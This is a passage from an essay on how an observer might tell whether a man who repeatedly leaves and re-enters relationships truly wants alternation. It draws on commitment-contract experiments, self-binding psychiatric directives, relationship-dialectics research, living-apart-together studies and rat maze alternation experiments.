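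People also have reasons to refuse such a pill, even if it would leave them more satisfied. In 2006 the philosopher Richard Arneson imagined that he was married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would replace all these desires with a taste for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and would give him more satisfaction over his lifetime. Many people would refuse it because they care about Sam and the others, not just about having desires they can satisfy. John Rawls had objected in 1982 that if more satisfaction were always a good enough reason to change, people would be "bare persons", ready to drop any attachment to become more satisfied. Arneson was less troubled by such a change, and thought that if a friend swallowed the pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's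 sake.

One argument for refusing is that the new desires will exist only if the person takes the pill. Someone who spends all his money today neglects wants he will have tomorrow. But if Arneson refuses the pill, he will never want the sermons, so he isn't neglecting any future want. By this argument, the man may turn down a pill that would make him love staying put without being unfair to his future self, even if the pill would make his life more satisfying.

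The argument is weaker in his case than in Arneson's, because the man already wants a lasting relationship some of the time, and the pill would only make that desire prevail over his other one. The unwilling addict would take a pill like that to get rid of a craving, and the man might take one for the same reason. His answer is therefore much better evidence of which of his wants he stands by than of whether those wants are consistent.

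He might also refuse because people are attached to whatever preferences they have. To check this, an observer can ask him to imagine that he has been happily settled for years and is offered a pill that would make him want to move every two years. If he would refuse that pill too, and can't explain why he would keep a different preference in each case, he may just dislike the idea of a pill changing what he wants.

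### People who sign contradictory contracts

The blocking pill is hypothetical, but people do sign commitment contracts. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered contracts to 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members chose between $80 with no conditions and $80 that they would get only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The second offer can never pay more than the first, so the obvious reason to take it is to make yourself go. 49% of members took it. When the target was 8 visits, 64% did, and at 16 visits, 32% did.

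The researchers also offered contracts that paid the $80 only if the member went fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% took these, depending on the target. Nearly half of the people who took a contract to go more often also took the contract to go less often with the same target. If the two choices had been unrelated, only about a third would have. Nobody can sensibly want both an incentive to go at least 12 times and an incentive to go fewer than 12.

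Carrera and colleagues checked whether people had misread the questions. Members who expected to make many visits thought they were likely to succeed under a contract for more visits and unlikely to under one for fewer, so they seem to have understood the difference. Only 3.5% failed an attention check.

The researchers think that people often misjudge what a contract is worth to them, and that some just like saying yes to offers. Such mistakes don't cancel out in a yes-or-no choice. Suppose 50 people in a thousand want a contract, and everyone has a 10% chance of choosing wrongly. About 45 of the 50 will take it, but so will 95 of the other 950. About two thirds of the 140 people who sign don't want the contract.

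Bad forecasts also affect who signs a contract. On average, members expected to go 11.5 times without any reward, but they went 7.2 times. The more a member overestimated, the more likely they were to sign up for more visits. When the researchers showed people their own attendance records and told them that earlier participants had been too optimistic, fewer people signed. The 12-visit contract added about 3.5 visits for people who had wanted it, but 35% of those who took up a contract missed their target. Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who chose the 12-visit contract lost the equivalent of $18.69 each on average, judged by their own long-run interests.

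Savings contracts can go wrong in the same way. In *When Commitment Fails*, John describes low-income clients who chose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it, 55% of whom defaulted and lost money. John suggests that many had set the penalty too low to hold them to the plan. A person who signs a contract may therefore know that they need help but misjudge how much.

How many people accept also depends heavily on the terms of the offer. In a Swedish gym experiment described by Lund University, over 82% of participants accepted some kind of contract, but only 41% of the group offered the chance to stake their own money did so. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) cites a list of 14 studies of contracts with penalties, in which between 11% and 73% of people signed, with an average of 22%. In its own experiment, 11% of pawnshop borrowers chose a fixed payment schedule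 when it was free. The researchers also required some borrowers to follow the schedule, which let them measure its effect on people who would have refused it.

Refusing a contract reveals little, since the consistent snack eater and the tempted one in Strack and Taubinsky would both refuse. Carrera and colleagues give an example in which the effort of a gym visit is equally likely to be anything from nothing to some maximum, and exceeds the benefit on at least one day in five. Then a person who thinks she gives later benefits at least 80% of the weight they deserve won't want a contract of any size, even if she knows she sometimes gives in to laziness. Someone who expects to be lazier may want one even less, because she expects to miss the target and pay the penalty.

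Carrera and colleagues think it is better to ask how much a reward is worth to someone. A consistent person who expects to go to the gym 13 times should value a reward of $1 per visit at no more than about $13. The members expected 12.92 visits at that rate but valued the reward at $18.30 on average, so they seem to have been willing to pay extra for an incentive to go. Some of that extra may only reflect a liking for the offer. Using only the increases in the reward above $1, the researchers estimate that people valued each extra visit at $1.78 on top of what they were paid for it. Errors are less of a problem here because answers that are too high can offset answers that are too low.

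An observer could offer the man two opposite contracts. Under one, he loses £500 if he leaves his partner within a year out of restlessness. Under the other, he loses £500 if he is still with her when the year ends. A man who signs both probably just says yes to things. If he signs only the first, and does so after reading his past forecasts, that is some evidence that he wants help with staying. If he signs neither, he may want alternation, or he may not know what the year will bring. (His partner may also have a view about the contracts.)

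### Instructions to overrule a later refusal

Some people with bipolar disorder, who have episodes of mania or severe depression between periods of health, want a stronger constraint than a financial penalty. They can write a self-binding directive, which tells doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a study of people's views in Germany, the person can't revoke the directive in the circumstances it was written for. This makes it the closest real equivalent of a blocking pill.

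*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 932 people who said they had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. In it, 77% thought self-binding was a good idea, 13% were ambivalent and 10% were against it. The researchers studied the reasons given by 565 respondents. Of the 463 supporters in this group, 411 (89%) said that illness distorted their thinking or their decisions. Several described becoming a different person. One wrote that they wanted to die when depressed but not when well.

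Of 65 people who rejected the idea, 26 said their thinking during an episode could still be valid. One enjoyed being manic and said it made them productive and moved their life forward in ways a hospital stay would prevent. About half of the opponents had practical worries, such as changing their mind while well and forgetting to update the document.

The 77% is probably not a reliable estimate for everyone with the disorder. The charity Bipolar UK sent the survey to 20,134 people on its mailing list, and only 5.6% completed it or a parallel version for carers. The question also began by saying that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. But even if the percentage is too high, the reasons respondents gave show what a person can mean by siding with one of their states against the other.

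People may also support self-binding directives without signing one. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues report in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023) that 69% of people in the same survey wanted a self-binding clause in their own advance directive. In the Netherlands, where the law has allowed these directives since 2008, very few people have completed one. Van Melle and colleagues attribute this to a lack of knowledge and support and a complicated legal procedure, so the low number doesn't show that Dutch patients want to be free to refuse treatment. All seven patients they interviewed had a directive, and most of the patients and professionals thought its main benefit was giving patients more control over their care. One patient said that deciding in advance preserved some of the autonomy they would otherwise lose in a crisis.

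Dutch law requires a self-binding directive to include much of the same detail as a well-worded question about the pill. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues explain in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023) that a directive must state the circumstances in which it applies, the treatment and its maximum length, and the conditions for ending it. An independent doctor must also confirm that the person is able to make the decision when writing it. Scholten and colleagues compared studies from Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and found that patients and professionals worried about outdated instructions and pressure from relatives.

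In *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023) found 50 articles that gave reasons for or against these directives. One academic objection is that a person who is ill may differ so much from the person who signed the directive that the earlier consent no longer counts. Scholten and colleagues found that people with practical experience rarely raised this objection.

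Someone who signs a directive may have a steady preference for treatment whenever they are ill, even when they will refuse it, so signing doesn't prove that their preferences are inconsistent. It does show that, when well, they don't endorse the refusal they expect to make. Someone who declines to sign may value what they think and feel during an episode, or may not trust the people who would carry out the instructions.

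The main argument for these directives doesn't apply to the man. Most supporters believe that illness damages their ability to decide, and they can point to episodes they regretted once they recovered. Neither being single nor living with someone damages a person's judgement in that way. If the man, while newly in love, wrote a directive against leaving, he would only be giving one of his states power over the other. He might write the opposite directive a month after a break-up.

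He could try something much milder by agreeing with a friend, in the middle of a stay, to wait three months the next time restlessness makes him want to leave. If the wish passes and he is glad he waited, it was probably a mood. If the wish lasts, his life may have gone stale, as Ruth's cottage does, or he may still imagine the alternative as better than it is. Waiting wouldn't correct Colin's forecast, so he would leave on the first day he was allowed to.

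## Look for the need behind the switching

If the man still wants to leave after waiting three months, it helps to know what he hopes to get by leaving. The LessWrong commenter who saw a conflict between closeness and freedom thought the man always wants both but notices only the one he is missing.

The commenter compared this to someone standing on your left foot. You shout at them to get off it, so they step onto your right foot, and you shout again. If it hurts enough, you may send them back and forth a few times before you realise you want them off both feet. Somebody who heard only the shouting would think you kept changing your mind.

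On this view, the man's wants are consistent, but he pursues them in a way that works poorly. He wants each state for the underlying need it meets, closeness or freedom, and some other arrangement might meet both. The commenter added that proving to such people that their actions are inconsistent and telling them to pick a side almost never helps, and that you have to find out how they are stuck.

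### Noticing only what is missing

Suppose the man scores three ways of living out of 10 for each need:

| | Closeness | Freedom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Living with a partner | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| An arrangement he hasn't thought of | 7 | 7 | 14 |

If he considered both needs, he would see no reason to move between the first two. But while he is single, he thinks only about closeness, which a relationship would raise from 2 to 9. Once he is in a relationship, he thinks only about freedom, which leaving would raise from 2 to 9.

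Both forecasts are correct but incomplete. Colin expects 10 from a place that gives him 3, whereas this man gets the closeness he expected but is surprised by what he gives up for it. Before a move, he should therefore write down separate forecasts for closeness, freedom and general mood.

The same habit could explain why he accepts single life when it is called freedom and refuses it when it is called loneliness, since each word makes him think of one need. An observer can mention both needs in one description, such as "You'd have your evenings to yourself and nobody to tell about them." If he then gives the same answer every time, he may have had a steady ranking all along.

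In the table, alternating gains him nothing, because his closeness drops to 2 as soon as he is alone. It would help if a need stayed satisfied for a while, so that a good year together kept him from feeling lonely for some months afterwards. Then he could do better by alternating than by staying in either state, and his behaviour would be very hard to distinguish from Ruth's.

### Vera and the house in the village

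Like Ruth, Vera has a flat in the city and a cottage by the sea. The flat is close to her friends but noisy, and the cottage is quiet but lonely. She can do without company or quiet for a short time. Each place is worth 10 a day to her when she arrives, and that value falls by 2 for each day she goes without quiet at the flat or company at the cottage, until it reaches 0.

Vera's figures are the same as Ruth's, although Ruth's places lose value because their novelty wears off. If each move subtracts 4, Vera also averages 6 a day by moving every two days, and 0 in the long run if she has to stay in one place. So both women would refuse the blocking pill and truthfully say they prefer alternating to settling in the flat or the cottage. As long as those are the only two places, Vera has a stable want for alternation too.

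Then a village house with friendly neighbours and thick walls comes up for rent. It offers less company than the city and less quiet than the coast, so it is worth 8 a day to Vera instead of 10. But she never goes without either there, so its value stays at 8. Ruth also values the house at 8 when she arrives, but for her its value falls by 2 a day as usual.

| Days in the house | Vera's total | Ruth's total | What either would get by alternating |
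|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 24 |
| 10 | 80 | 16 | 60 |
| 30 | 240 | 16 | 180 |

Vera should take the house and stop moving, but Ruth tires of it as she tires of everywhere else. A short trial wouldn't show that Ruth tires of the house, because after two days there she has done exactly as well as she would have by alternating. The trial has to last longer than the person usually stays in one place.

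Colin would also leave the house, because he always expects 10 from the next place. The observer can tell him from Ruth by his forecasts.

A third place may also help someone who wants variety. If Ruth's places regained only 1 for each day she was away, two would not be enough for her two-day schedule. Three equally good places would be enough, because each would go unused for four days after two days of use. An observer should therefore watch whether the person settles in the new arrangement or keeps switching and adds it to the rotation.

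Settling isn't conclusive either. Ruth would stay in a house that levelled off at 7 only because it was better than moving. To find out why the house suits someone, the observer can take away one thing it offers. If the neighbours leave, Vera should start to miss the city in particular.

Before the house came up, alternating was the best Vera could do with two places. She would also lose 180 if she spent a month searching and got nothing out of that month, and it would take her 90 days in the house to make that up.

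### How to find the need

For the man, the procedure might go like this.

1. List what each state gives him and what it lacks, using things he has said or done. He may never have mentioned freedom, and may have left two partners because he couldn't sleep next to them.
2. A month after each move, ask what he misses. He should miss closeness when he is single and freedom when he isn't. If he only ever misses one particular woman, the guess about closeness is probably too general.
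3. Write down the need you suspect, and what would persuade you that you were wrong.
4. Find an arrangement that would meet both needs, or describe one in detail. It might be a partner who works late and likes to be left alone, or a home with a room that is only his.
5. See whether he stays in it, and whether he still wants to leave.

Before he rearranges his life, the man can try getting a little of what he is missing without switching, much as the starling experimenters changed the birds' diet without adding a decoy. He could stay with his partner and spend one weekend a month alone. If he becomes less restless, he was probably short of freedom. But any holiday might cheer him up, so he should also try equally pleasant weekends away with her.

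### Autonomy and connection in couples

Communication researchers have long studied a similar pair of wants, which they call autonomy and connection. In 1990, Leslie Baxter published a study in which 106 people looked back over the stages of their romantic relationships. She examined three tensions, between autonomy and connection, openness and privacy, and predictability and novelty. People reported these tensions in about three quarters of the stages. The tension between openness and privacy was the most common at first, and the other two became more common later.

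People's satisfaction with their relationship did not correlate significantly with whether they reported the tensions, but it did correlate with how they dealt with them. That fits the commenter's view that the man's wants are fine and he just handles them badly. But this is only a correlation, and happy couples may find any problem easier to deal with.

Couples can cope with a tension by favouring one side on some occasions and the other side on others, which a textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges calls alternation. The textbook also lists denial, in which they ignore one side altogether. Kirkwood Community College's *Relationship Dialectics*, citing Baxter, warns that always satisfying one need and ignoring the other may be a sign of trouble.

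These couples take turns within a relationship, perhaps spending Saturdays apart and Sundays together, while the man goes through a break-up and a search to get the same two things. Vera's figures show how much this difference could matter. If a move lost her 0.25 instead of 4, her best stay would be half a day and she would average 9, which is more than the house gives her. So someone with two needs may do best by alternating if each switch loses them little enough.

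This complicates the third-option test. If the man settles down with a woman he sees only at weekends, he may like having both closeness and freedom, or he may like alternating between them. A fairer test would use an arrangement without regular alternation, such as living with someone who gives him time alone when he wants it.

Similarly, if the man's unmet need is for novelty, no steady arrangement can meet it for long, so the two-needs explanation becomes hard to distinguish from a want for alternation.

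Baxter's research also doesn't show that one person wants both things all the time. A First Look, a website that accompanies a textbook on communication theory, explains that she places the tension in the relationship between two people rather than in either person's mind. She stopped calling the tensions contradictions, partly because the word suggests a psychological conflict between desires.

If she is right, the man's wants may depend on whom he is with. With a partner who needs more time alone than he does, he might be the one who asks for closeness. An observer should find out whether he has ever had such a partner, and what he complained about then.

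### Couples who live apart

Some couples have a steady relationship but keep separate homes, which might meet both needs. *Is ‘living apart together’ a real advantage for patients* reports that about one person in ten in wealthier countries lives this way, though their reasons vary and some are only testing the relationship before moving in together. For *It Protects Them From Me*, Hicks (2020) interviewed 13 Black women aged 59 to 74 about why they lived apart from their partners. Their main reasons included protecting their freedom, but also keeping their existing arrangements with relatives who lived with them.

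The best figures come from Britain. In *Living Apart Together and Older Adults' Mental Health in the United Kingdom*, Hu and Coulter (2024) used surveys of 15,237 people aged 60 to 85 to compare each person's mental health in different years. People scored slightly higher on a scale of well-being when they had a partner in another home than when they were single, by about 0.09 standard deviations for women and 0.17 for men. They did about as well living with a partner as living apart from one.

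On average, then, a separate home added little, and it didn't make people settle. About 29% of people living apart from their partners had left the arrangement by the following year, compared with about 10% of unmarried people living with a partner. The gap is wider than it looks, because most of those who stopped living apart became single, while most of those who stopped cohabiting got married. If 29% left every year, half would be gone in about two years.

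That seems to count against the idea that people stop switching once they have both closeness and freedom, but separate homes also make a break-up easier. Men's well-being fell by 0.14 standard deviations when they went from living apart from a partner to being single, compared with 0.33 for men who had been cohabiting. In both Ruth's and Vera's calculations, stays are shorter when switching is easier. Many of the couples who lived apart may also have been new ones who would have parted soon anyway.

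Pandemic lockdowns changed how much time couples spent together, regardless of what they wanted. *Relationship satisfaction in the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that couples shut in together did not become less satisfied, and that satisfaction fell when couples had less time together, whether or not they shared a home. This is unexpected if people need both closeness and freedom, and anyone who thinks that too much closeness drives people apart has to explain it. Perhaps most of these people had enough freedom to begin with, or were glad of company when they couldn't see anyone else.

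Neither study looked specifically at people who keep switching. A more useful study would follow men like this one to see whether they stay longer with partners who keep their own homes than they did with partners they lived with.

### Rats in a maze

Rats can't tell us what they are missing, so psychologists have had to change the maze and watch what the rats do. In 1925, Edward Tolman described rats running in a T-shaped maze, where they could get back to the food box by turning either left or right. They tended to alternate. Tolman called this "a positive tendency in and of itself", which is close to saying that rats simply want to alternate.

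*Learning Through Stimulus Satiation* (Wells, 1956) reviews later experiments that looked for what caused the tendency. A rat that chose at random would change sides half the time. Heathers found that rats changed sides 85.6% of the time when they had 15 seconds between runs, 65.6% after two minutes, and 50.3% after fifteen minutes. The effect could last longer if the experimenters first sent a rat to the same side repeatedly. Zeaman and House found that all such rats changed sides when they could choose immediately, 71% after 12 hours, and 51% after 24.

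The rats' choices therefore depended on their recent history, but it was unclear which part of that history mattered. One theory, based on Clark Hull's work, was that a rat tires of the movement it has just made. Murray Glanzer proposed instead that it has had enough of what it saw. Both theories predict the same choice in a T-shaped maze, because a rat that reverses its turn also ends up in the other arm.

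Glanzer tested whether rats tire of turns or of places, using a cross-shaped maze with a starting box at each end. If a rat starts from the south and turns left, it enters the west arm. Next time it starts from the north, facing the other way. If it tires of turns, it should now turn right, which takes it back into the west arm. If it tires of places, it should go east, which means turning left again. Glanzer's 26 rats alternated arms, repeating the turn to do so. Estes and Schoeffler used another maze in which rats had to repeat a turn to reach the unvisited side. After ten runs to one side, every rat did so.

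Other results were more mixed. In a cross-shaped maze like Glanzer's, Walker found that half the rats alternated turns and half alternated arms. Rothkopf and Zeaman rotated the maze 180 degrees between runs, and 69% of the rats' choices alternated turns. Walker and his colleagues then rotated a cross-shaped maze to separate the effects of an arm's appearance, its position in the room and the turn leading to it. According to Leckart's summary in *Satiation Learning* (1963), appearance mattered most, followed by position and then the turn.

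Even "position" could mean several things. Douglas (1966) gave rats their first run in one maze and their second in another maze in a different room. He concluded that they alternated between directions in space and also weakly avoided their own scent trails. But Potegal, Day and Abraham found just as much alternation when the second maze stood at right angles to the first as when the two were parallel (*Maze orientation, visual and vestibular cues in two-maze spontaneous alternation of rats*). That result is hard to explain with a simple theory about direction.

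William Dember asked whether rats avoid what they have had enough of or look for something new. He let them look through glass doors at a black arm and a white arm of a maze. Then he made both arms the same colour and opened the doors. The rats tended to enter the arm that had changed, even though neither choice let them avoid a colour.

Food doesn't seem to explain the switching either. Leckart gave rats between 0 and 20 rewarded runs to one side of a maze, one run a day, and then let them choose once a day for ten days. The familiar side still had food and the other side had none, but rats that had made at least six runs to the familiar side preferred the other one.

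When the man leaves, he usually loses his partner, his routine and his shared home all at once, so nobody can tell which of them he was tired of. But his life sometimes includes something like Glanzer's second starting box. If his partner once went abroad for three months while they stayed together, he still had the relationship but not the daily company. If his wish to leave disappeared while she was away, he may have been tired of living together rather than of her.

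### Needs that fit anything

Anyone can invent a need to fit what a person does. An observer can say that the man leaves because he needs freedom and returns because he needs closeness. If he stays an extra year, the observer can say he needed security. If he then leaves a partner who gave him plenty of freedom, the observer can say it wasn't the kind he needed. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that any behaviour fits any goal also applies to needs. A guess about a need is useful only if it predicts something the observer doesn't already know.

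The rat researchers had the same problem, since saying that rats explore because they have an exploratory drive explains very little. But some of their theories made predictions that could fail. If rats alternate because a turn tires them, harder work should make them alternate more, but it did so in only one of the three tests described here. Solomon tilted the arms of a maze by 16 degrees, and alternation rose from 74% to 90%, but it didn't rise when he strapped weights to the rats. Dennis lengthened the last section of a maze to as much as 38 feet, and that made no difference.

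Sheldon (1969), in *Preference for Familiar Versus Novel Stimuli*, similarly tested whether rats want novelty. She put rats in a strange environment and let them approach something familiar or something new. They preferred the familiar thing at first, then the new one once they had got used to the environment. When she made the environment stranger again, their preference tended to shift back toward the familiar. A need for a moderate amount of novelty predicts this pattern, while a simple need for novelty doesn't.

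If the man has a need like that, he should be least likely to leave his partner in the month he starts a new job in a new city. If he lacks freedom, he should have stayed longest with the women who left him alone the most. The observer should write down these predictions before looking at the man's history.

Someone else in the thread made a gloomier guess, that evolution gave people circular wants because chasing them helps spread their genes. If so, an arrangement that met both of the man's needs would only make him notice a third. He would leave Vera's house, as Ruth does, but because of a new complaint, whereas Ruth's only complaint is that she has been there for a week.

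The two needs may also conflict so badly that no third option would meet both. Part of what he values in living with someone may be that neither of them can easily walk away, which he can't have while keeping his freedom to leave. He would then have to choose one of the two lives or keep switching between them, and a friend who told him to look for something better would be wasting his time.

### Wanting the thing itself

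The search for needs can go too far in another way, because people also value things for themselves, which is why the Alignment Forum essay warned against reading every want as a means. If the man wants only closeness from his partner, then his sister, his old friends and a dog might supply it. He may agree, and find that he doesn't need a partner. Or he may have plenty of closeness and still want her, in which case he wanted more than closeness.

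An observer can check whether a supposed need explains the switching by asking the man what he would still miss if that need were met another way. If he can name something, either the observer has overlooked a need or the man values that part of his life for its own sake. He doesn't have to justify it further, because explanations have to stop somewhere, and it would be odd if they always stopped at general needs such as "closeness" and never at a person.

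People can value alternation for its own sake. Someone who enjoys both warm and cool days might still not want to live at a steady 18 degrees, because they like the seasons to change. But this is rarer than it looks. The thread's example of sensible alternation, sleeping and waking, may be closer to Vera's case than to Ruth's. People want rest and time to do things. If a drug gave them all the benefits of sleep while they were awake, many would take it and never go to bed again. Others would refuse because they would miss falling asleep and waking up.
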